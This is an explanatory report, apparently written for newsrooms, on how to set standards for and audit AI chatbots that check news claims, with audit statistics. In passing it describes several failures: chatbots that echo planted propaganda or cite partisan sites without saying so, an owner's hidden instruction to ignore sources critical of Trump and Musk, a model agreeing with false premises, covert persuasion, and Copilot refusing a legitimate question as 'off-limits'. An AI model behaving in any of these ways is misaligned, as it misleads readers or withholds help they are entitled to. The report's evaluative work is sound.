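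Blocking the sites' domains only partly helps, because the same text can reappear at another address. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites, in March 2025. It then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK, according to The Decoder. Chatbots with web search also confused century-old newspapers with Russian propaganda sites that had similar names.

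Planted stories can also appear in an answer that starts out correct. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, a Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. An auditor who graded only the verdict on the original claim would have passed this answer.

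A list of approved sources would exclude most of these pages, but it wouldn't exclude an approved outlet's mistakes. In June 2025, a false claim spread that China had sent a mystery military transport plane to Iran. Cargolux, the Luxembourg cargo airline concerned, said its tracking data confirmed that no flight had entered Iranian airspace. NewsGuard pointed out that the claim had been carried by both The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au, which had NewsGuard's highest reliability score, 100 out of 100. Chatbots treated the story as fact. A checker that required two reputable sources would have found two, so for claims like this it needs to look for the original evidence, in this case the flight data and the airline's denial.

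### Six audits and one better result

NewsGuard has repeatedly measured how often chatbots repeat false claims about the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared August 2024 with August 2025, and its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) added results for January 2026. NewsGuard later tested 11 chatbots in two languages on ten pro-China falsehoods, half of them about Taiwan.

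| Audit | Responses with false claims |
|---|---|
| June 2024, Dougan's network | 32% |
| August 2024, claims in the news | 18% |
| August 2025, claims in the news | 35% |
| January 2026, claims in the news | over 28% |
| 2026, pro-China claims in English | 24% |
| 2026, pro-China claims in Mandarin | 33% |

These figures don't form a trend. NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, so each audit uses new ones, and a harder set would raise the figure without any change in the chatbots. The averages also combine three kinds of prompt: neutral questions about the claim, questions that assume it is true, and requests for help spreading it. An editor choosing a research tool cares mainly about the neutral prompts.

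Rates for individual chatbots are even less reliable. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Gemini's rate of false responses rose from 7% to 17% in a year. Inflection's chatbot had the highest rate, at 57%, and Perplexity's was 47%. These percentages are all consistent with 30 responses per chatbot, in which case Gemini would have gone from two false responses to five, which could easily be chance.

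The overall rise from 18% to 35% is harder to put down to chance, and abstention explains part of it. In 2024 the chatbots often declined to answer questions about news and politics, whereas in August 2025 they answered every prompt, as NewsGuard acknowledged. If they declined 30% of the prompts in 2024 and every answer was either right or wrong, then 26% of their answers that year were false, and a little under half of the rise came from answering more often. Right answers would also have increased, from 52% of prompts to 65%. By the scoring rule used earlier to set thresholds, that trade is worth making only if a wrong answer does less than about three-quarters as much harm as a right one does good, which few editors would accept for claims about a war or an election.

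NPR and NewsGuard got a much better result in a test in August 2026. They wrote 30 questions on Chinese, Iranian and Russian narratives and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. Huo reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the false stories. They did better than both the search engines and the AI summaries that appear above search results.

Part of the improvement is probably real, because newer models may be better at recognising an unreliable site and searching further. Part may come from the choice of narratives, since journalists have often already exposed well-known foreign propaganda. Unlike the EBU study, this test compares chatbots with what readers would otherwise use. Someone who leaves a chatbot because of its errors and goes back to search results may end up worse informed about this kind of story.

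The poor result for search summaries is more worrying because so many people see them. Google says its AI Overviews search summaries have 2.5 billion users a month. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites that figure to argue for independent testing. Summaries also have to appear almost at once, which probably leaves little time for a second search or a closer look at the sources.

The gap between English and Mandarin suggests that a chatbot's resistance to propaganda depends on what else has been published in the language. Chinese state media supply much of the Mandarin coverage of Taiwan's status, so a Mandarin search is likely to return more of their reporting. But a chatbot can also do worse in English. When the French newspaper Les Echos tested the chatbot of the French company Mistral on false claims about France, President Macron and his wife, the chatbot repeated them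 58% of the time in English and 31% in French (Euronews, 2025). French journalists had presumably covered those rumours more thoroughly. A publisher should therefore test a chatbot in each language on stories from the countries where people speak it.

### Partisan sites in answers to voters

A source can slant an answer without containing anything false. In September 2026, two NewsGuard analysts writing in Politico magazine examined "pink slime" sites, which are partisan websites that look like independent local newspapers. They wrote queries based on recent coverage of the US midterm campaign by six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, then put the queries to seven chatbots. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) includes long extracts from their article.

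The chatbots cited at least one of the sites in 48.2% of 168 responses. ChatGPT did so most often (70.8%), followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%). With only 24 responses from each chatbot, this ranking is uncertain. The overall rate is also higher than an ordinary voter would encounter, because the analysts asked about stories they knew the sites had covered.

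More seriously, only one of the 81 responses that cited a pink slime site (a count calculated from the percentages) mentioned that the source was partisan. Citing a campaign's website is legitimate if readers know whose it is. By not disclosing the partisanship, the chatbots failed to attribute their evidence correctly, even where every fact was accurate.

The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of responses and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The analysts suggest that this may have more to do with left-leaning sites posting far more often than with any bias in the models. If so, whoever publishes the most pages may get the most citations, and software has made pages cheap to produce. This is a different problem from the one in the PolitiFact test, where the sources also leaned left but were mostly reputable.

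State-owned media raise the same question of disclosure. In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as China's Global Times or Russia's RT in 35% of answers about foreign policy, with ChatGPT at 51% and Grok at 44%. Some of those citations may be proper, since the Global Times is a reasonable source for what the Chinese government wants people to believe, though it is a poor source for what happened in Taiwan.

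Forum AI also judged that 90% of the answers about elections failed on at least one of accuracy, bias and choice of sources. The rate of factual errors is more informative. Nearly 36% of the answers contained one, and Grok had the highest rate, at almost 52%. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, they leaned left, while Grok mostly leaned right. A newsroom could test its checker for this kind of lean on matched claims from both parties that professional fact-checkers rated the same, comparing how often it wrongly rejects true claims from each party.

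Sources can be slanted by language as well as by party. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a real-time audit of six chatbots, using news from six of the BBC's regional services. Only one of those services publishes in English, yet nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, with English Wikipedia first. The chatbots performed worse in Hindi, which the researchers link to this reliance on English-language sources. A Hindi speaker who asks about a local event may get a figure from an international outlet that differs from the one in the Indian press, with no sign that it came from abroad.

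### Instructions from the owner

A chatbot's operator can slant its answers directly through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every question and that users normally don't see. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns Grok's developer xAI, spread misinformation. That May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Both times, xAI blamed unauthorised changes to the prompt and reversed them. After the second incident, it began to publish Grok's system prompts.

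The May change was obvious to anyone who used Grok that day, but the February one was harder to notice and would do more harm in a fact-checking tool. A reader who opened every citation would have found real articles that supported the answer, and could not have known which articles the instruction had excluded. Detecting this kind of filter requires comparing answers over time. If answers on one subject change suddenly while the other answers and the evidence stay the same, someone has probably altered the instructions.

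Publishing the prompt is a safeguard because outsiders can compare each version with the last. But a company can also influence answers through the model's training or by ranking some sources lower in its search tool, and neither appears in the prompt. A political slant in the answers also doesn't prove that the owner ordered it. Grok's rightward tilt in the Forum AI study could come from instructions, training or the posts on X that it reads.

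### Agreeing with the person who asks

The user can slant an answer too. Someone might ask a chatbot, "Why did unemployment fall by three percentage points last year?" That premise is false because the rate in the minister's example fell by only 0.15 points. An honest answer corrects the figure before explaining anything. An overly helpful model will list reasons, each of which may be true by itself, for a three-point fall that didn't happen.

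Which? tried this with a question about ISAs, British savings accounts that are tax-free up to an annual limit. The question deliberately gave the wrong limit, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected it, TechRound reported. This was only one question, and it was about personal finance rather than news, but it shows why tests with neutral wording can overstate a chatbot's accuracy. Full Fact's reporters worded their questions neutrally, so misleading wording did not cause the 39 major errors in their trial.

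Journalists are as likely as anyone to ask leading questions, because they usually have a theory about the story they are working on. A newsroom can test whether such questions sway its checker by phrasing each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and as if it were false. The verdict should be the same each time because the evidence is the same. If it shifts to match the wording, the checker is repeating the reporter's opinion.

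### How far a slanted chatbot moves opinion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

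The result is reassuring about hidden nudges in everyday use, the kind of slant people fear most. The effect may be small partly because economic policy seldom comes up in ordinary chatbot conversations. Politics would come up constantly in a news assistant, so the effect there could be larger. Even a 1-point shift could matter in a close vote if millions of people used the same product, although the experiment measured policy views, not votes.

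Slanted facts may also work differently from slanted arguments. The people in this experiment already had an opinion to defend, whereas someone who asks how many people are unemployed usually has no figure in mind. In the experiments by He and colleagues, a single wrong verdict lowered readers' average trust in a true headline.

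## Setting the standard: what to require of an AI news intermediary

Tests can show that a checker is overconfident in Serbian or cites partisan sites without warning, but someone has to decide how much of either is acceptable. Fact-checkers, broadcasters, press-freedom campaigners and AI researchers have all written relevant standards, but none sets a numerical limit on how far a system's stated confidence may differ from its actual accuracy.

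### Three standards and what they ask

The oldest is the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) code, from September 2016. According to Poynter, external assessors review every signatory each year. IFCN's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists 31 criteria on fairness, sources, funding, method and corrections. Signatories must identify their sources in enough detail for readers to repeat the work. They must prefer primary sources and check each key element against more than one named source, unless only one exists. They must also present the relevant evidence on both sides and disclose any interests that might influence a source's evidence.

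A human fact-checker who behaved like some of the chatbots described earlier would breach this code. For example, the chatbots that cited "pink slime" sites almost never disclosed that the sites were partisan. Because of the code's preference for primary sources, a fact-checker following it would also have checked the false story about a Cargolux flight to Iran against the airline's tracking data.

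The code mentions neither AI nor calibration. It is open only to organisations set up to fact-check, so a chatbot company can't sign it. Some fact-checkers have written their own rules for AI, such as the *Code of Conduct on the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Technologies* (2025) from Croatia's Faktograf.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025), the BBC and EBU's standard for chatbots, names four parts of a good answer: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sourcing. It also lists 38 kinds of failure, 14 of them about sources, with examples from the study of 22 broadcasters. One Copilot answer to the BBC described a bird flu vaccine trial as under way in Oxford and cited a page from 2006. Another, to a question from Czech Radio about NATO, presented a politician's praise for the alliance as fact.

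The toolkit comes closer to addressing calibration than the IFCN code does. It requires a good answer to convey how much certainty a statement deserves, and it lists "over-confident tone" as a failure. But both of its examples of that failure are political judgements, including ChatGPT's remark that Marine Le Pen's situation was "a turning point in French politics". An editor can object to the tone of such a remark but can't score it as right or wrong. The toolkit has no test to catch a system that states 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time.

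Reporters Without Borders (RSF) and 16 partners published the Paris Charter on AI and Journalism for news organisations in November 2023. The Nobel laureate Maria Ressa chaired the commission of 32 people from 20 countries that wrote it, according to the Canadian Journalism Foundation's *The Paris Charter on AI and Journalism*. As InPublishing summarises the charter's ten points, AI systems used in journalism should be independently evaluated before use, and media outlets should remain accountable for everything they publish and ensure that readers can trace where content came from. None of the ten points concerns calibration. The publishers' association WAN-IFRA (2023) helped draft the charter but declined to endorse it, citing "specific concerns from publishers", and reaffirmed its support for principles that publishers had agreed among themselves.

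### Negligent falsehoods

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) contains the most developed proposal for judging AI statements. It would require AI systems to avoid "negligent falsehoods". A statement is a negligent falsehood if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of its time could feasibly have recognised this. Judges would consider what information the system had, how well current AI understands the subject, and what standards of evidence apply there, but not why the system made the statement.

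If a checker confirms the minister's 3% from an official table that the statistical office misprinted, it is not negligent, because it had good reason to trust the table. It is negligent if it has a search tool and still confirms the 3% on 2 March, a day after the office published its revision. The Cargolux story is harder to judge, because two reputable outlets gave a chatbot reason to believe it, but the airline's denial was also available.

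The standard also rises as the technology improves. An invented quotation that was hard for a model to avoid in 2021 counts as negligence in 2026 if ordinary software can check it against the transcript.

Evans and colleagues chose this standard over honesty, which they define as saying only what the system believes. Nobody can reliably inspect a model's beliefs, and training that rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood could produce a model that believes the falsehood. An editor can compare a model's answer with its evidence without knowing what the model believes. But Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system could fully meet a standard that only forbids falsehoods by never making a statement.

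Evans and colleagues want AI systems to be well-calibrated and to avoid misleading people with true statements. They group these qualities under "broad truthfulness", which they leave out of their proposed standard because it is too vague to enforce. This undersells calibration, which is one of the easier qualities on their list to measure when a system states probabilities as numbers. The difficulty is that calibration can only be judged across many verdicts, so a body that rules on one disputed statement at a time cannot measure it. Such a body could still object to overconfidence in a single statement, though. Evans and colleagues suggest that even a claim more than 50% likely to be true could be unacceptable if the system made it sound much more certain than that.

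They suggest that users ask follow-up questions to catch answers that mislead without saying anything false. Someone told only that unemployment fell last year could ask, "Would I change my mind about this if I researched it for a day?" A truthful system would then have to mention that unemployment rose by more the year before. This is a useful habit for a reporter, but a reader who has no reason to suspect an omission is unlikely to ask.

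### What the law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure but does not require answers to be true. Companies that provide chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless that is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on generated text. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the one delay, which gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the other disclosure duties were not delayed.

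Separately, "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Pinsent Masons quotes the exception that matters most to newsrooms: no label is necessary if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

*Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the guidelines issued in July (European Commission, 2026), explains that this exception requires reviewers to examine the substance of the text and to have relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control includes the power to reject the text on grounds such as its facts or sources. Checking the spelling doesn't count as review, and an editor who approves a fact box without reading its sources probably can't rely on the exception.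 Volunteer raters on X probably don't qualify as reviewers either, though X already labels its AI-written notes.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although authorities can consider proportionality for smaller companies. The rules also cover providers outside the EU whose output people use there. National authorities handle most enforcement, but the EU's AI Office takes over in some cases, including AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. A voluntary code of practice offers companies an approved way to comply, and its second part covers published text, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

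The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* use the word "calibrate", but they apply it to readers, who should be able to adjust their trust once they know they are dealing with AI. A label does little to help them do this because it is the same on every answer, right or wrong, like the 75% that the checker in the earlier example always stated.

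British competition law affects the sources of AI answers. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator impose rules on the company's conduct. In January 2026 the regulator proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI Overviews, and that Google should take practical steps to attribute their content properly in AI results. Better attribution would help readers check an answer. The opt-out would protect publishers, but if the most careful outlets used it, the summaries would rely on weaker evidence.

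Defamation law addresses falsehood directly, but only when it damages someone's reputation. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had not believed it. Four months later, a Hamburg court provisionally barred xAI from spreading Grok's false statement that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The cases differ in law and remedy, and neither gives a newsroom much assurance that a court would hold its AI supplier responsible for an error.

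### Match a professional or do better

A newsroom could reasonably require an AI checker only to match a professional fact-checker. Professionals also make mistakes, and the EBU study had no human baseline to show how many. A stricter standard could also exclude tools that are better than what readers would otherwise use. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, for example, chatbots handled foreign propaganda better than search engines.

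Evans and colleagues argue for holding AI to higher standards than people. Unlike a journalist, a model that invents quotations has no job or reputation to lose. High standards should also eventually cost less to enforce on AI than on people, because a company can record every statement a model makes and automate much of the checking.

Scale strengthens the case for holding AI to a stricter standard than human fact-checkers. A fact-checker who publishes 200 checks a year and gets 1% of them wrong makes two mistakes a year. A chatbot with the same error rate that answers ten million questions a day makes 100,000 mistakes a day, and nobody has time to correct them individually.

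The two positions are easier to reconcile if accuracy and transparency have separate standards. For accuracy, a professional working on the same claims with the same time and sources is a demanding but fair comparison. The standard for transparency can be higher, because software can link every sentence to a passage, compare every quotation with its source and keep a complete record of its changes, which few human fact-checkers could do on every article. Evans and colleagues would set the standard low enough that ordinary uses remain affordable, but they accept that it may be right to wait for better systems where a falsehood would do great harm.

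### With and without an editor

EU law already requires a label only on unreviewed text. Yezza and colleagues justify their sourcing rules by arguing that users must be able to check a chatbot's answer themselves because no editor sees it.

The case for holding reviewed and unreviewed text to the same standard is that a false sentence misleads readers equally whether or not an editor approved it. A lower standard for reviewed text also gives newsrooms that want to avoid labels an incentive to record token reviews, and readers can't tell whether the editor read the sources or only clicked a button.

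A rough calculation shows how much an editor's presence should count. Suppose a newsroom will accept one wrong verdict in every 20 it publishes. Without an editor, the system must be right 95% of the time. Now suppose editors perform like the participants in the study by Warren and colleagues, who let through 36% of the wrong verdicts and sent back 27% of the right ones. A system that is right about 90% of the time would then meet the same limit:

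(0.10 × 0.36) ÷ (0.10 × 0.36 + 0.90 × 0.73) ≈ 5%

Review of that quality therefore lets the newsroom tolerate about twice as many errors from the system, but it doesn't make a poor system safe. A sensible standard defines a good answer the same way everywhere and requires a higher success rate where the answer goes straight to the public.

### Verdicts or only evidence

Systems that only presented evidence would avoid some of the problems with AI verdicts. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, when ChatGPT was wrong about a claim, people did better with Wikipedia passages than with ChatGPT's explanations. Evans and colleagues describe a cautious system that would make only statements that are easy to verify. If asked whether minimum wages reduce employment, it could report what surveys of economists have found and summarise the main arguments, much as a knowledgeable journalist would.

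But many readers want an answer and may not have time to compare sources. People in the same experiment were about as accurate overall with the explanations, and much faster. Withholding a verdict can also mislead. If a chatbot lists "evidence" for and against a claim that an official table settles, it makes a settled question look open. A system that presents only evidence still has to select it, so it can slant the reader's view while appearing neutral.

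An AI fact-checker should give a verdict when the sources settle the claim, and show the evidence for it, as the IFCN code requires of human fact-checkers. When informed people disagree or the claim has several readings, it should present the evidence and explain why it gives no verdict.

### Who answers for an error

The Paris Charter holds the publisher responsible, and there is a good argument for that. The publisher chose the tool, decided how much to review its output and put its name on the result. Readers have no relationship with the company that trained the model. Ars Technica retracted an article that misquoted a man using words another company's software had made up, and knowing where the words came from would have been little comfort to him.

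Publishers can reply that they cannot inspect the training data or stop a supplier from replacing the model overnight. Apple's alerts are the clearest case in their favour, because the BBC's logo appeared on false headlines that the BBC had neither written nor approved. RSF, which led the work on the charter, has since argued that developers should be accountable for harm to reliable information. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, RSF welcomed the 2025 summit declaration's mention of information integrity but criticised the lack of concrete measures.

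Platforms often write the standing instructions, choose the search tool and decide where the answer appears, even when another company made the model. A platform can also require every system it hosts to meet a standard, as X does when it decides which AI note writers may publish.

Evans and colleagues assign responsibility by cause. The developer is responsible for a system that does not reliably aim at the truth, and the "principal", whoever deploys and instructs the system, is responsible for instructions that lead it astray. They would penalize nobody if the system was misled by an outside source it had good reason to trust. European law already divides duties in a similar way. DLA Piper (2026) notes that several Article 50 duties can apply to one system at once and fall on different companies.

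In practice, the fairest rule is to hold each company responsible for the errors it was best placed to prevent:

| Error | Best placed to prevent it |
|---|---|
| A reporter publishes an AI-generated quotation without checking it | The publisher |
| A phone rewrites a publisher's headline as a false alert | The phone's maker |
| A hidden instruction excludes critical sources | The company that operates the chatbot |
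| A model update makes a tested checker less accurate | The model's developer, if it gave no notice |

The division of responsibility between a newsroom and its supplier concerns who should pay for an error and fix its cause, but it shouldn't affect what readers can expect. A newsroom that publishes a false verdict owes its readers an immediate correction, even if it hasn't yet settled with its supplier who was at fault.

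### Official standards and free expression

Market pressure alone may not produce truthful systems. Evans and colleagues argue that users can't detect every falsehood and so can't reward the companies that avoid them. Much of the benefit of truthfulness also goes to society as a whole, through greater general trust, so any one company has less reason to pay for it. They compare this with corruption, which remains common in many countries even though most customers would rather deal with honest firms. Existing laws against fraud and other lies often require an intention to deceive, a test that is hard to apply to a model. A rule for AI output would still leave people free to say what they like.

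The danger of such a standard is that someone has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues take this seriously, invoking the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. A government could appoint sympathetic judges, whose early rulings would become precedents, or training material for the AI systems that make later rulings. Even an impartial body can be wrong while the evidence is still developing. Under a strict standard, a public health agency could have had trouble if it wanted its chatbot to say in mid-2020 that COVID-19 was airborne. Rules for AI might also spread to human speech, for example if people came to expect an AI-checked statement behind everything a politician said.

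Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems be free to express almost any view with suitable caveats, including the view that the official judgement is mistaken. They also propose that judgements rest on evidence, stay open to revision, and come from several bodies or a decentralised one. They would treat it as a warning sign if a standard banned an opinion regardless of its caveats.

These protections are sensible, but a government bent on censorship could remove them. A safer law would regulate the process, for example by requiring systems to disclose their sources, operators and changes, and would leave verdicts to independent testers who can contradict each other. Full Fact, NewsGuard and the EBU already do such testing. The IFCN takes a similar precaution by refusing signatory status to organisations whose editorial work a state, party or politician controls. The EBU has also pressed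 regulators to enforce existing laws on information integrity, digital services and media pluralism. A well-sourced falsehood such as the Cargolux story can satisfy process rules, but it is easier to correct than a false official verdict that no chatbot may dispute.

### Six requirements

An editor choosing a system needs something more specific than any of these codes. The six requirements below are drawn from several sources, none of which contains them all, and some are much better supported than others.

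| Requirement | Example of a failure | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Each factual claim leads to a source that supports it | The link works, but the figure isn't on the page | IFCN; Yezza and colleagues; Paris Charter |
| The answer is no more certain than its source | "May have fallen" becomes "fell" | Yezza and colleagues |
| Stated confidence matches results in each language and main topic | Verdicts at 90% are right 90% of the time in English but 60% in Polish | Evans and colleagues, for calibration in general |
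| The system abstains when evidence is thin, and explains why | No coverage of an event becomes "it did not happen" | Evans and colleagues |
| Corrections are visible to people who saw the error | The operator changes the answer without a notice | IFCN |
| The supplier announces changes to the model, instructions or search | Verdicts shift overnight and the newsroom isn't told | Inferred from the Paris Charter and Evans and colleagues |

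The sourcing requirement has the broadest support, and it should apply to the specific passage rather than the outlet. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, it gave precise figures that appeared in neither of the two sources it cited. Yezza and colleagues also count a source as hard to check if it is behind a paywall or in a different language from the answer. A multilingual newsroom can't always avoid foreign-language sources, but it can show the original passage beside a translation.

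A comparison of certainty has to cover who makes each claim as well as hedging words such as "may". If the source attributes a claim to a minister, the system should too. The system can express less certainty than one source if another contradicts it, as long as it cites both.

The requirement for calibration by language or topic comes from test results, such as the large differences between languages that Saju and colleagues found; no code includes it. A supplier that can't show results for a language should leave the confidence figure out of its answers in that language. Words such as "likely" are not a substitute for the figure, since Liu and Cohan found that the meaning of such words shifts from one set of questions to another.

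Abstention also needs a limit. Yezza and colleagues count refusing to answer legitimate questions as a failure, citing Copilot's statement to the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that one of the country's biggest criminal cases was "off-limits". Evidence about the case was plentiful, and Copilot refused because of its restrictions. A system should therefore state whether it found no evidence, found conflicting evidence or has instructions to avoid the subject. It should not label a claim false for any of these reasons.

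Corrections are hardest for chatbots. Under the IFCN code, fact-checkers try as far as possible to ensure that people who saw the original also see the correction. A chatbot company that stores conversations could add a notice to the affected ones and publish a log of serious errors. These steps would reach more people than silently improving the next answer, though not everyone.

The duty to announce changes has the least support in the codes. The Paris Charter calls for evaluation before use, and Evans and colleagues note that certification works only if the deployed system is the one the certifier tested. Evaluation and certification both lose their value if a supplier can replace the model a week later. A newsroom's contract can require the supplier to announce changes early enough for the newsroom to repeat its tests, and to let it keep the old version until it has finished. Readers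 of a public chatbot have no such contract, so they depend on a published list of changes.

If a system met all six requirements, its answer to the minister's claim would show that the headcount fell 3%, from 2.00 million to 1.94 million, and that the rate fell 0.15 percentage points, with a link to the official table. It would keep the minister's "may have" and explain that the minister had not specified which measure they meant. After the revision on 1 March, the same answer would show a 1.5% fall in the headcount, with a note of the earlier figure and the date of the change.

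## Running the audit: samples, measures and access

An editor can't tell from one good answer about the minister whether a system meets these requirements, so an audit asks the system many questions. The auditor sets the rules beforehand, because someone who picks the questions or the pass mark after seeing the answers can get almost any result.

### Fix the use and the harm

The auditor starts by writing down what the system will be used for and which mistake would do the most damage, because the same answers could pass for one use and fail for another. A newsroom that publishes verdicts on politicians should worry most about calling a true statement false, since that accuses someone of misleading the public. If it uses the software only to sort a queue for human checkers, the worst mistake is to put a dangerous falsehood at the bottom, where nobody will look.

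The newsroom then sets a pass mark, such as serious errors in no more than 5% of answers, and defines "serious". The EBU's definition, an error that could materially mislead the reader, is a workable start. A newsroom might add any false statement that damages a named person's reputation.

### Sample what people ask

Published fact-checks are easy to collect but make a poor sample, because most of the claims in them are false. Of the posts that Grok rated either "true" or "false" when X users asked about them, it rated 51.4% "true", according to *Fact-check?* (2026). Grok may have been wrong about many of those posts, but users probably ask about a much more even mix of true and false claims than published fact-checks contain.

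The best audit sample is a random draw from the system's own logs. Before launch, a newsroom can use sentences from its own copy or questions that readers have sent in. *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes Forum AI's set of 3,135 political prompts. Nearly half came from Reddit and other places where people discuss politics, experts wrote about a quarter to probe rare failures, and the rest were synthetic.

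A random draw contains few of the cases where systems tend to fail, such as breaking news, smaller languages and contested topics. The auditor should therefore sample more of these than their share of traffic, then weight the results back. In this invented audit of 800 answers, each answer belongs to only one group:

| Group | Share of traffic | Answers sampled | Serious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
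| Breaking news | 5% | 200 | 24 (12%) |
| Smaller languages | 10% | 200 | 16 (8%) |
| Contested topics | 15% | 200 | 12 (6%) |
| Everything else | 70% | 200 | 4 (2%) |

The raw error rate is 56 out of 800, or 7%. Weighted by traffic, it is 0.05 × 12% + 0.10 × 8% + 0.15 × 6% + 0.70 × 2% = 3.7%. The newsroom should publish the four separate rates along with the weighted one, because a system with an overall rate of 3.7% is still unfit for breaking news if it gets 12% of breaking-news answers badly wrong.

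### How many answers are enough

For a simple random sample, the number of answers needed depends on the expected error rate p and the acceptable margin E:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

To estimate a rate near 5% to within 1.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, an auditor needs about 811 answers (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.015²). A margin of 3 points requires 203 answers, and a margin of 1 point requires 1,825.

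To show that a system's true error rate is below a limit, an audit must observe a rate that is below it by some margin. A system that makes 41 serious errors in 811 answers has an observed rate of 5%, but its true rate could easily be 6%. For an audit of the same size to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%, the system can make no more than about 29 serious errors.

A small newsroom can learn something from fewer answers if it finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 answers would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none therefore supports a rate below 1%. A single error would raise that limit to about 1.6%. The calculation assumes that the raters catch every error. If they miss a third, finding none supports only a rate below 1.5%.

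These formulas treat every answer as independent, but errors tend to cluster within a story. If the auditor asks ten questions about each story and the errors within a story have a correlation of 0.1, the sample has to be 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, so 811 answers become about 1,540. Asking only one or two questions per story, across more stories, needs fewer answers in total.

The main cost is people's time. If two raters each spend 20 minutes on an answer, 811 answers take about 540 hours.

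### Test the whole chain and each part

Suppose a system picks out the right claim 95% of the time, finds adequate evidence 90% of the time, judges it correctly 95% of the time and rewrites the result faithfully 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of items that survive all four steps is

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 79%

A supplier could truthfully advertise that every part works at least 90% of the time even if about one item in five goes wrong somewhere. That estimate assumes the parts' errors are independent, which they may not be. The share of items that come through intact could be anywhere from 77%, if the errors never overlap, to 90%, if they all fall on the same difficult items. The auditor can find the actual share only by running complete items from source to published text.

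Testing each part separately shows where to spend money. In this example, raising the evidence step from 90% to 95% would lift the total to 83%, while raising the rewriting step from 97% to 99% would lift it only to 80%. To test one part, the auditor gives it correct input by hand. Usmanova and colleagues did this by replacing a system's search results with passages chosen by people.

A system that records its intermediate steps is much easier to test. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes one in which a model labels each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim and gives a confidence score. A program then accepts a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if at least one passage has the matching label with a confidence of 0.6 or more. For "supported", the model must also have marked the evidence as covering everything the claim asserts. If the claim contains words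 such as "said" or "according to", a second call to a model checks whether the passages establish who said it and when. A verdict that fails any of these checks becomes "not enough information".

An auditor can count how many wrong verdicts each rule stops and how many right ones it discards. The rules still rely on the model's own assessments, so they can't stop a wrong verdict when the model confidently misreads a passage.

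### Write the answers first, then allow disputes

People who know the system's verdict are inclined to agree with it, so checkers have to write the reference answers before anyone sees the output. For each claim, a checker records their verdict, the passages that justify it, any other reasonable reading and the date. The date matters because the right answer can change, as it did for the minister's claim on 1 March.

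The answer key will contain mistakes, and when the system's error rate is low, they badly distort the measured rate. Suppose a system gives the wrong verdict on 5% of true-or-false claims, and the answer key is independently wrong on 5%. The two will disagree on about 9.5% of claims, so the system will appear to make nearly twice as many errors as it does.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable expert answer keys are in *DeepFact*. They asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields, and included some claims with known answers without identifying them. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Most of the hidden claims (120 of 143) contained planted errors, so the result mainly reflects how often experts miss a mistake in a long technical report. News claims are usually simpler, but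 a tired journalist can also miss a changed number.

Huang and colleagues then tried a method they call audit-then-score. When a model disagrees with the answer key, it has to submit a verdict with its evidence. An expert compares this with the existing justification and changes the key if the model's case is stronger. The model gets its score only after this review. After three rounds with increasingly capable models, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%.

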